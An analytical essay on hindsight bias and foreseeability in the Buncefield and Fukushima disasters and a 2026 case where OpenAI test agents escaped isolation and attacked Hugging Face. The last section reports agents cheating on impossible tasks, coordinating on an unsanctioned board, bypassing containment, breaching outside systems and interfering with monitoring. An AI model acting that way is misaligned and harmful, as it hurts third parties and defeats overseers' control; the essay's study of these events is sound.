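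The Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009) records that Total and Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, its joint venture with Chevron, conceded that the physical damage was a foreseeable consequence of the explosion. This is narrower than conceding that they should have foreseen the explosion itself. The concession is also weak evidence of what engineers could have known, because Total may have made it to protect its reputation, as StrategicRISK's *What risk managers must learn from Buncefield* (2010) suggests.

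The parties already agreed that the supervisor had been negligent. Steel found that staff at Total's head office were also at fault for not providing an adequate system to prevent the overfilling. Total's lawyers had raised the problem of hindsight, arguing that the report of the August 2003 near miss would not have caught head office's attention at the time as it does now. That argument is reasonable in principle, but Total called no evidence about why head office had failed to react.

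Steel also relied on standards that existed before the accident. Both sides accepted American Petroleum Institute guidance as best practice. The guidance warned against using high-level alarms to control routine filling, but more than 20% of fills at Buncefield had set off such an alarm. Total's own safety rules required a risk analysis of tank filling, which nobody had carried out, and a review of procedures after a near miss.

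In the criminal case, which ended in 2010, Total pleaded guilty to three charges and was fined £2.6 million. The joint venture was fined £1.45 million. The charges concerned their safety duties and the pollution, not a failure to predict the strength of the blast. StrategicRISK quotes the Board as saying that the circumstances behind the event were predictable "even if the consequences were not", which fits the evidence well.

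### How investigators create hindsight

Sidney Dekker, who studies human error and accidents, describes several ways an investigation can introduce hindsight bias in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002). He warns against becoming a "retrospective outsider", who looks back on a series of events that seems to lead to an inevitable outcome and points out where people went wrong.

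Investigators reduce many overlapping events to a single sequence. "The gauge stuck, nobody noticed and the tank overflowed" is accurate, but it leaves out what else was happening that night. Control room staff were also handling a delivery from a second pipeline and had a stock check to finish, road tankers were loading for much of the shift, and low-level alarms kept sounding on another tank.

Investigators also pick out and group the clues that turned out to matter. The gauge's 14 failures fill one sentence in an accident report, but they happened over 15 weeks and several shifts, among hundreds of hours of ordinary work.

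Finally, investigators find a standard afterwards and judge people against it. A large company has so many manuals and memos that a search will usually turn up a rule that somebody broke. In 2001 a Total manager wrote in an email that control room staff should be reminded to check the free space in the tanks at least once a shift. A critic could easily use this email against the supervisors, but it seems nobody ever sent them a written instruction. The rule about reviewing near misses is a fairer standard, because it was already in force and applied to the people Steel criticised.

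The central method in Dekker's *The Field Guide* is instead to reconstruct how the situation looked to people as it developed. The investigator lays out the events in order and asks, for each stage, what information people had, what they were paying attention to and what they were trying to achieve. The table covers the first step, listing the events of the night at Buncefield in order.

| Time | What was happening | What the control room had to go on |
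|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | A new shift took over, ten minutes after Tank 912 began to fill | A handover sheet that mentioned the delivery but gave no flow rate or finishing time |
| 03:05 | The gauge stuck | A steady reading, at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen |
| 05:20 | The tank began to overflow | The same reading and no alarm |
| 05:50 | The mist was spreading beyond the site | A tanker driver's report of a strong smell of petrol |
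| 05:53 | Pipeline staff at another site began raising the flow from 550 to about 900 cubic metres an hour | No notice of the change |
| 05:59 | The overflow continued | A colleague's radio message that a tank seemed to have split |

After the radio message, the supervisor shut off the wrong pipeline, thinking it was filling Tank 912. Steel concluded that the supervisor had probably been confused all night about which pipeline was filling which tank. That could explain why he did nothing for so long. The pipeline he had in mind was filling Tank 915, which had enough room to last beyond the end of the shift, so if he had confused the two tanks, he would have seen no reason to hurry.

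This reconstruction may be wrong. The handover sheet correctly recorded which delivery was going into Tank 912, and neither supervisor gave evidence in the civil trial. An explanation of why someone's actions made sense is also constructed to fit a known outcome, so investigators should test it as carefully as an explanation of why the person was careless.

The best-known warning about hindsight in a British accident inquiry is in the 1989 report on the Clapham Junction rail crash, which killed 35 people after faulty wiring left a signal unable to show red. Anthony Hidden, the lawyer who led the inquiry, wrote that almost any human action or decision can be made to look worse in "the misleading light of hindsight", and that critics must always keep this in mind.

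### Signals, noise and 1,000 concerns

In Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, a signal is evidence that points to a particular danger. Noise is all the other evidence, which is irrelevant or points somewhere else. Before the attack, American codebreakers had intercepted a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, as well as Japanese requests for information about ships in other ports. After the attack, it was easy to see which request mattered.

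A simple calculation shows how much noise even a good reviewer can produce. Suppose the file on a new plant contains 1,000 concerns, of which one is fatal and 999 are harmless. A reviewer has a 50% chance of flagging the fatal concern and a 5% chance of flagging each harmless one. The expected number of false alarms is

999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

If the reviewer flags the fatal concern, the managers receive about 51 flags and cannot tell which one is real. If they have time to investigate ten, chosen at random, they have about a 20% chance of picking the real one. The reviewer had only a 50% chance of flagging it, so the overall chance of catching the flaw is about 10%.

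If the plant then explodes, investigators will find either a clear written warning that managers ignored or a reviewer who missed a fatal flaw, depending on whether the reviewer flagged the fatal concern. The reviewer was equally skilled in both cases, and either way the account leaves out the 50 false alarms. To judge the managers fairly, an investigator should ask for the complete list of flags and check whether anything made the fatal one stand out.

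Noise is a weaker excuse at Buncefield than in this example, because the trouble with the gauges kept coming back, while the managers in the example get a single warning. Some of the checks were also quick, such as making sure a lever had its padlock, so fifty false alarms would be a much lighter burden than if each one took a week to investigate.

### Can anyone still be blamed?

Dekker regards human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in an organisation, and *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* describes it as a judgment that people make in hindsight. Critics can object that this leaves nobody accountable, because everyone can point to circumstances that explain what they did. The supervisors at Buncefield had a misleading screen and, with overtime, sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. The operations manager was under so much pressure that he offered to resign shortly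 before the explosion. The joint venture's board had no employees and met only twice a year. The company's auditors checked that safety systems existed but didn't test whether they worked. If these explanations also excuse what people did, nobody was to blame for the spill of 300 tonnes of petrol.

Understanding why an action made sense to someone doesn't make it acceptable. Investigators can first establish what each person knew and could change, and then ask whether that person met the duties that applied at the time. Total's head office received a report in 2003 that a gauge had stuck and a tank had almost overflowed. The company's rules called for a review, but there is no sign that anyone at head office responded. Not responding would have been a failure even if no tank had ever exploded.

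Looking at the supervisor's circumstances also led to more accountability higher up. Steel had already decided that Total was liable for the supervisor's negligence, so he didn't strictly need to examine head office, but he did so partly because it might be unjust for the supervisor alone to bear the blame. Hidden warned about hindsight but still criticised British Rail for supervising and testing the wiring work at Clapham Junction poorly.

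Dekker's method has a practical weakness because it depends on people explaining what they knew, and an organisation that expects blame may prefer to keep them quiet. Total did not call any of the supervisors as witnesses, and Steel counted this against the company when he decided whether bad practice in the control room had helped to cause the explosion.

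## Fukushima: a tsunami estimate in the files

Almost three years before a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan, the plant's operator calculated that one could be high enough to do so. In the Buncefield case, nobody had calculated the force of the explosion in advance. A document that names the failure mode and predates the failure is about the strongest possible evidence that the failure was foreseeable, because nobody can have written it in hindsight. Yet Japanese judges and investigators who studied much the same documents have disagreed about whether anyone should have acted on them.

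### What the operator knew before the wave

Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) received permission in 1966 to build the plant. It designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. Tepco raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, so they would have stayed dry in a tsunami of any of these heights.

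In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, which runs along the coast. The Headquarters concluded that an earthquake causing an unusually large tsunami could happen anywhere along the trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, which had no record of one. It put the chance of such an earthquake at about 20% in 30 years for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular stretch. The following year it rated its confidence in parts of the assessment as C on a scale from A to D. In 2006 the government's disaster planning council left the Fukushima stretch out of its scenarios.

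The assessment gave no wave height for the plant. Tepco's own work produced one in 2008, when engineers assumed that the source of a destructive 1896 tsunami lay off Fukushima and calculated that the water could reach 15.7 metres on the south side of the site. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes a prediction of up to 15.6 metres to the assessment itself, which would date the specific warning six years too early.

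Staff presented the result in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the assumption was sound, and Tepco built no new defences in the meantime. The company reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011.

Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site that reached about 15 metres in places. The water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment in the basements, and three reactors melted down.

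The two heights are similar partly by coincidence, which makes the calculation look more like a successful forecast than it was. The engineers had assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, and the real one released more than ten times as much energy. Their estimate of 15.7 metres was for the south side, but the real wave also came over the ground in front of the reactors. They were right that seawater could rise several metres above the ground on which the reactors stood, and this mattered most for safety.

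### Why the rulings disagree

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made, and that Tepco and its regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. The courts then had to decide narrower questions about particular people and precautions. The table lists three of these questions.

| Body | Was such a wave predictable? | Was the prediction reliable enough to require action? | Would the precaution have worked? |
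|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary commission, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supreme Court on the state's liability, June 2022 | Left open | Left open | Probably not |
| Tokyo District Court in the shareholders' suit, July 2022 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Tokyo High Court in the same suit, June 2025 | No | No | Not the deciding issue |
| Criminal courts, 2019 to March 2025 | Not clearly enough to convict | No | Not the main issue |

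In the Supreme Court case, people harmed by the accident argued that the government should have forced Tepco to act. The majority held that even if the government had done so, Tepco would probably have built a sea wall designed mainly to stop water from the south-east, and that the larger wave of 2011 would have flooded the plant anyway. Judge Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that Tepco could also have made the buildings watertight. *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, notes that the decision overturned high court rulings against the state in three of the four cases before the court.

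Whether a precaution would have worked depends on the wave that actually came, so it can be judged only in hindsight. But finding that a sea wall would have failed doesn't show that the state had regulated Tepco well. If a wave of exactly the calculated size had arrived, the same wall would presumably have stopped it, and the majority would have had to decide whether the government should have required one. The state therefore escaped liability partly because the tsunami was larger than estimated. Luck affected judgments of Baron and Hershey's surgeons in a similar way, except that here the worse outcome helped the party being judged.

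Less than four weeks later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay Tepco 13.3 trillion yen in a suit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf. According to AP, the court found that the executives had failed to take the utmost precautions despite knowing that a major tsunami could cause a serious accident. The judges thought that watertight doors and similar measures would probably have prevented the disaster. Their disagreement with the Supreme Court majority was largely about which precaution Tepco should have considered. A sea wall has to be high enough and in the right place, while a watertight room can protect a generator from water from any direction.

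The Tokyo High Court reversed this judgment in June 2025. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the judges did not regard the long-term predictions as "pressing data" that required immediate measures. The shareholders had argued that Tepco could have placed an emergency power source on higher ground, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and the executives had replied that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

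The criminal case began with a complaint from residents in 2012. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel voted twice to prosecute three executives, so court-appointed lawyers took over. The charges included causing the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted all three, doubting that the 2002 assessment was objectively reliable. The High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* noted that this conflicted with the previous year's judgment in the shareholders' case. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died by then.

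Two differences help explain why the executives were acquitted but lost the civil case in 2022. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than a civil claim, and the judges at the criminal trial asked whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down until its defences were ready. An uncertain estimate may not justify closing a power station but may easily justify fitting better doors. A court that considers only the most expensive precaution will therefore tend to find the warning too weak.

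The High Court's 2025 ruling is harder to defend as a statement about foreseeability. Tepco's engineers had identified the failure mode and estimated the tsunami's height, so the dispute was over whether the estimate was worth acting on. The low confidence rating and the planning council's decision to leave Fukushima out both support the executives. Asking outside engineers to check a surprising result was also a reasonable first step. It is much less clear why the company did nothing else for nearly three years while it waited for their answer.

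Some of the evidence against the executives also comes from before the tsunami. CNIC reports testimony that the defendants delayed or rejected measures that employees had asked for and an executive committee had approved. CNIC is a partisan source, and the testimony came after the accident, when people may misremember what they thought. But if the documents from 2008 confirm that staff wanted to act, hindsight bias can't explain the staff's judgment.

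In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. Hand's rule gives a rough answer. A 6% chance of such an earthquake in 30 years is about 0.2% a year, and 0.2% of the 13.3 trillion yen in the shareholders' judgment is about 27 billion yen a year. Even someone who thought the assessment exaggerated the danger tenfold could have justified spending 2.7 billion yen a year on prevention. The true amount may be well below this, because the loss was calculated after the accident and not every such earthquake would have flooded the reactors. But a nuclear operator could have known in 2008 that a meltdown would be ruinous.

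By the definition used here, the flooding of the site was foreseeable for a nuclear operator with almost three years to respond, although the magnitude 9.0 earthquake was not. The criminal courts may still have been right to acquit, because they had to be sure that individuals were guilty.

Rulings from 2026 have not changed the state's position. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes a case that 221 evacuees brought in Osaka. In September the district court rejected their claim against the government, on the grounds that regulating Tepco would hardly have prevented the accident, but ordered Tepco to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total. The plaintiffs said they would appeal, and one complained that courts have followed the Supreme Court's decision since 2022. In October the Tokyo District Court ordered Tepco to pay 212 residents 63 million yen, according to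 Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026). Other evacuees had settled with Tepco in August, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault. A court can therefore order Tepco to compensate evacuees without deciding what anyone could have known in 2008, so these payments do not amount to further findings that Tepco should have foreseen the wave.

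### How the written record changes after a disaster

Judges and the public learn about a disaster mostly from accounts written afterwards. The psychologist Aileen Oeberst and colleagues used Wikipedia to study how such accounts change, because the site keeps every earlier version of its articles. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018), a dissertation by one of those colleagues, includes the research.

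The researchers chose 33 events, such as elections, sports results, scientific discoveries and disasters. For each event, they took three versions of the German article: the last one before the event, the first one that reported it and the one online eight weeks later. Ten people who did not know the research question rated how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely.

Only the articles on disasters became more suggestive. Their ratings did not rise in the first version after the disaster but did in the version from eight weeks later, when writers had had time to add explanations. This fits Groß and Bayen's finding that a bad outcome does not automatically look foreseeable. Explicit phrases such as "it was not surprising" appeared in few articles and did not become more common.

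Oeberst and colleagues describe the evidence on disasters as robust, which seems too strong. The category contained six articles, and the differences between the latest version and the two earlier ones were barely statistically significant. The finding of no effect in the other categories is also based on five or six articles each, though a follow-up on a single state election supports it. In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) found hindsight bias in people's own judgments of the election but not in the Wikipedia article about it.

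A laboratory experiment tested whether writers pass on their own bias. The researchers gave 176 people the same short newspaper items about an invented dam in Spain and asked them to write an encyclopaedia article. Some also learned that the dam had collapsed. Articles by people who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale of how strongly the text suggested a disaster, and the others averaged 1.92. Writing with other people made no significant difference.

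The Fukushima article was one of those that had become more suggestive. In an online study, 446 people from six countries read the English version from either just before the disaster or eight weeks after it. Those who read the later version rated the accident about 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale and 0.27 points more foreseeable on a five-point scale. The disaster was world news, so readers already knew what had happened, and the difference came from the article. Ratings of inevitability did not differ between the groups.

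A second study repeated the comparison with 59 Americans and 85 Vietnamese, who read the text in their own language.

| Readers and rating | Article from before the disaster | Article from eight weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, likelihood (1–11) | 6.69 | 7.80 |
| Americans, foreseeability (1–5) | 2.69 | 3.54 |
| Vietnamese, likelihood (1–11) | 4.88 | 5.19 |
| Vietnamese, foreseeability (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.43 |

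Only the American ratings in the table differed significantly between the versions. An earlier study, Oeberst, von der Beck and Nestler's *Reading about explanations enhances perceptions of inevitability and foreseeability* (2014), found an effect among German and Vietnamese readers, with no significant difference between the two groups. It also found that the later article made the disaster seem more inevitable. Such articles do appear to influence readers, but the size and form of the effect vary from study to study.

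Calling this influence a bias is also debatable. According to von der Beck, the later Fukushima article was more suggestive mainly because it included facts that were known before the disaster but missing from the earlier version, such as the risks of the reactor type. A reader who learns that a reactor type has a weakness has good reason to think an accident was more likely. But the reader would be wrong to assume that anyone who looked up the plant in February 2011 would have found all these facts in one place.

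The same applies to Tepco's calculation. Almost every account of the accident now mentions it near the beginning, but in 2008 it was one of the many documents that a large company produces. Its prominence today is therefore weak evidence of how much attention it deserved then. But however later accounts present it, the company had the calculation and a senior executive had seen it.

### Hindsight bias as an excuse

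Roese and Vohs illustrate hindsight bias with a manager who hires an employee and has to dismiss the person a year later. Senior management investigates, finds "warning signs" that the manager should have noticed and gives the manager a poor evaluation. The example is convincing if the signs were a vague reference and a short gap in the employee's work history. But if a former employer had warned the manager in writing before the hiring that the applicant had stolen from customers, the manager could not reasonably blame the poor evaluation on hindsight bias.

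Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call disasters of this kind predictable surprises. *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), a review of their book, quotes their definition, in which an event takes people by surprise even though they had all the information they needed to anticipate it and its consequences. Istari's *Predictable Surprises*, a summary of their *Harvard Business Review* article, lists psychological, organisational and political barriers that stop companies from preparing. For example, an executive may not want to believe the warning, one department may never pass it to another, or a group that would have to pay for the precaution may block it.

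Their idea fills a gap in the research on hindsight. In a typical experiment, the researchers decide what information everyone receives, so nobody has ignored anything. Such experiments can show that knowing an outcome makes people judge it more foreseeable on average, but not that a particular judgment is wrong. The average effect is also fairly small. It can change the verdict in a close case like the drawbridge, but it is hardly a reason to dismiss a written estimate of a tsunami 5.7 metres higher than the ground around the reactors.

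However, the definition is too easy to satisfy. After almost any disaster, an investigator can find the necessary information somewhere in the organisation. In the swimming pool example, the architect, the pool engineer and the electrical contractor each had part of it. When each person knows only one piece, there may be nobody who could anticipate the accident. The review also criticises Bazerman and Watkins for relying mainly on two examples, one of which is aviation security before the terrorist attacks of 2001. A book that starts from disasters will find ignored warnings, but it can't show how many similar warnings came to nothing. People can therefore apply the label "predictable surprise" in hindsight.

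Organisations do use the opposite argument. Total used it about the near miss at Buncefield but called no evidence of how head office had seen the report at the time. An honest defence based on hindsight needs that evidence, including which other warnings competed for attention and why a competent person ranked this one low. Tepco's executives at least gave a reason that a court could check, which was that experts doubted the assessment. A court cannot check the claim that "hindsight is 20/20", which applies equally well to careful and reckless companies.

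### Testing a warning from before the accident

Four tests help to distinguish a warning that people should have acted on from one that seems impressive only in hindsight. They are most useful if investigators apply them to each person separately.

**Was it dated?** A document from before the accident is better evidence than a memory of having been worried, because people tend to misremember their earlier views. The relevant date is when the person or organisation being judged received the warning. Muto received the 15.7-metre figure almost three years before the tsunami, but the regulator received it only four days before. According to a Tepco employee's email that came out in the evacuees' lawsuits, the regulator told Tepco in August 2002, soon after the long-term assessment, to calculate the tsunami from an earthquake off Fukushima, but gave way when the company resisted. A case against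 the regulator therefore has to rely mainly on its failure to insist on that calculation.

**Was it specific?** A useful warning specifies where and how things could go wrong, in enough detail to suggest a precaution. Tepco's estimate of water several metres deep around the reactor buildings suggested protecting the generators, which a general warning of a great tsunami in northern Japan would not have done. A warning can be useful even if some of its details are wrong. Tepco's engineers assumed a different earthquake from the one that occurred, but a precaution against the flood they described might still have helped against the actual flood.

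**Did it reach someone who could act?** Muto had the authority to commission a study and could have proposed interim protection, whereas a technician who saw the same figure could only have passed it on. If a warning stays with people who have no power to act, whoever designed the reporting system may be at fault. Executives can't excuse themselves by saying that a poor system kept them ignorant.

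**Could people tell the tsunami estimate apart from warnings that came to nothing?** This is the hardest test because it requires investigators to look for warnings that others have since forgotten. They would need a list of all the internal studies from the same years in which Tepco found that a hazard exceeded a plant's design, and what became of each. The decision to wait for more evidence on one study would look much more reasonable if there were fifty of equal quality than if there were only two or three.

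The behaviour of similar organisations can also help show what was foreseeable. Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant about 110 kilometres to the south, raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The wave there reached about 5.4 metres in 2011. Water got through openings that workers had not finished sealing and disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept running. The comparison isn't exact, since Japan Atomic Power was responding to a different estimate and needed only a modest wall. But it shows that a Japanese nuclear operator could act on a tsunami estimate within a few years without knowing that a wave was coming.

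Organisations can also manipulate these tests. A company that never commissions a calculation will have no dated warning in its files, so the lack of one doesn't prove that an accident was unforeseeable. Tepco's engineers did calculate a figure, and it became the main evidence against their superiors. This illustrates Lempert's worry that companies may prefer not to look for risks. A court can reduce this danger by also asking what a competent operator would have calculated. Reviewers, by contrast, are tempted to protect themselves by sending managers specific, dated warnings about everything. Such warnings would easily pass the first three tests but fail the fourth.

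## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: was it "entirely foreseeable"?

California is suing OpenAI over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", although California says it has seen very little of what OpenAI wrote beforehand. The judges who disagreed about Fukushima, by contrast, could read Tepco's calculation.

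### What happened in July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. KQED, a California public broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Within days, hundreds of the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They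 seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Hugging Face, however, had concluded that the agents wanted the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

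Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They looked mostly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but provides little evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew before the test, which matters more for foreseeability.

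### California's case and OpenAI's reply

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the argument that the attack was foreseeable rests mainly on four allegations about the time before it:

- OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and did not behave predictably.
- During experiments, it deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into the models it releases.
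- In the preceding weeks, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also pointed to steps OpenAI has taken since July, such as publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

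The reply is a fair complaint about being singled out, but it doesn't answer the claim about foreseeability and may even support it. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly say that nobody saw it coming. The other labs' experience would help OpenAI if they recognised the problem only after the attack, but Pusateri's statement doesn't give a date for when they did.

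A court might not need to decide the question of foreseeability, just as no court had to in the Buncefield cases. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and part of it concerns whether OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. Judges could decide that part by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did.

### What people knew before the attack

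The oldest warnings came from OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General, the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These warnings are broad, like the pool engineer's note that "the pumps may present risks". They show that OpenAI took the subject seriously, but not that anyone expected its own test to go wrong.

OpenAI had also made a formal commitment to safety when it restructured in 2025. Bonta's office negotiated concessions under which safety "will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The binding agreement made an internal committee responsible for reviewing each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), from the newsletter Shopifreaks,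 which relays a Politico report. Bonta's office therefore has a stake in whether the break-in is judged foreseeable, since people who think the agreement was too weak could blame the state as well as the company.

In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a new coding model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched the model. The accusation came before the attack, but it was about the release of a product rather than the isolation of agents in a test.

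In May METR published a report on how agents behave inside leading AI companies. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and agents had acted deceptively in about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* describes the report's conclusion as partly reassuring. Agents could secretly start small unauthorised operations, but these would not survive a thorough investigation. In June, OpenAI could have cited this as a reason for confidence, although it is reassuring only if somebody investigates.

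| Date | Evidence | What it gave a reviewer reason to expect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Agreement with California | Nothing about the danger itself, but a duty to review each model |
| February 2026 | A "high" cybersecurity rating | Serious damage if a model attacked a real system |
| May 2026 | METR's figures on cheating and deception | Cheating in difficult tests |
| Weeks before the attack | Signs of escape, as California alleges | Agents reaching and misusing outside systems |

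The last row matters most because, if OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents had left a test and used somebody else's systems, they had already seen a milder version of the July attack. Wijk and colleagues confirm that earlier incidents occurred during training but did not examine them.

"Ignored or missed" also covers two different failures. If a manager read a report of an escape and let the next test go ahead, someone at OpenAI who could act had a dated and fairly specific warning, much like Tepco's estimate. If the signs were in computer logs that nobody read, nobody decided to take the risk. OpenAI might still be at fault for not looking, but California would have to show that a competent company would have looked and understood what it found.

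### What came out only afterwards

California also cites facts that nobody outside OpenAI knew before July, including some that perhaps nobody inside knew either. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents".

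This figure could be very damaging, but so far the incidents have no public dates. If sixty losses of control happened before 8 July, starting another large test with the same safeguards would be hard to defend. If most of them happened later, or if OpenAI found them only when it searched its records after the attack, they would be much weaker evidence of what it knew at the time. The public also doesn't know how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a company might both count as a loss of control.

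The state alleges that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information. These attacks may have happened before the one on Hugging Face, even though they were discovered later. If so, they would help show what OpenAI could have found by looking, but not that it ignored them.

The suit also mentions two disclosures from the autumn, both of which Boone describes. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to interfere with its monitoring, and a month later it published research which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures are relevant to the order California wants, which would make OpenAI change its future practices. But they were not available to anyone who approved the test, and readers who see them alongside the events of July can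 easily mistake them for warnings.

### Misbehaviour, an attack on another company and the missing safeguard

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. OpenAI had reason to expect that some agents would misbehave in tests, because METR had found that they often cheated. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which suggests that it saw a risk in letting them reach the internet, but also that it acted to reduce it.

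An attack on another company is a more specific failure mode, and OpenAI can point out that this one surprised even experts. One of the three independent investigators called it an "absolutely wild incident" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence and described what had been surprising about it. Hindsight bias usually makes people understate their surprise, so an expert who admits to it deserves some weight. Few people seem to have imagined hundreds of agents working together for days to find out how a test was scored.

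But the investigators did not have OpenAI's internal records before July, and a reviewer didn't need to imagine all of this. The failure mode that mattered was simply that agents that are good at hacking, and have instructions to hack, get out of the test and attack a real system. A reviewer could take that seriously without predicting why the agents would do it, how many would join in or which company they would choose, and without knowing about the previously unknown software flaw that, according to OpenAI, they used against Hugging Face. Similarly, the flooding at Fukushima was foreseeable even though the size of the earthquake was not.

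OpenAI can also defend its decision to remove safeguards for the test. A company learns little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try, and it is safer to find out before release than after. But without those safeguards, the test's containment becomes the main protection for everyone else, so a careful reviewer would have checked it more thoroughly than usual.

People can know that an attack is possible without knowing which safeguard is missing. After the attack, OpenAI said that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. A reviewer in June would have had to find a particular gap in an environment that OpenAI's engineers believed they had closed off, so these measures were less obvious then than they look now. Checking that every task was solvable might have removed much of the agents' incentive to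 cheat, but few people would have foreseen that a faulty test question could lead to an attack on another company.

Monitoring is a better candidate, because it can work even if nobody has predicted how the agents will get out. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the board to the evening of 8 July and the first successful extraction of data from Hugging Face to early on 11 July. Staff who had noticed the board on the first night would have had about two days to stop the test. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

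OpenAI's monitoring may have been normal for the industry. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions that tell the models how to behave. It was still reasonable to expect OpenAI to question the standard practice, because it designs these tests itself and employs some of the people who know most about them. It was reasonable to expect the same of the regulator's specialists before Buncefield.

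### The documents that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be a risk assessment that OpenAI wrote before 8 July. If it listed an attack on an outside company and gave reasons for thinking the isolation was good enough, a court could judge those reasons. If it did not mention such an attack, the court could ask whether a competent reviewer would have included it. If OpenAI wrote no assessment, it could not use the lack of a written warning as a defence.

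The safety committee's records would also help show whether its members examined the test in detail or considered only models close to release. The committee's task was to review each model, but the attack came partly from an experimental model that OpenAI had not released, and partly from the way many agents behaved together. If the members considered only models close to release, even excellent reviewers could not have caught the flaw.

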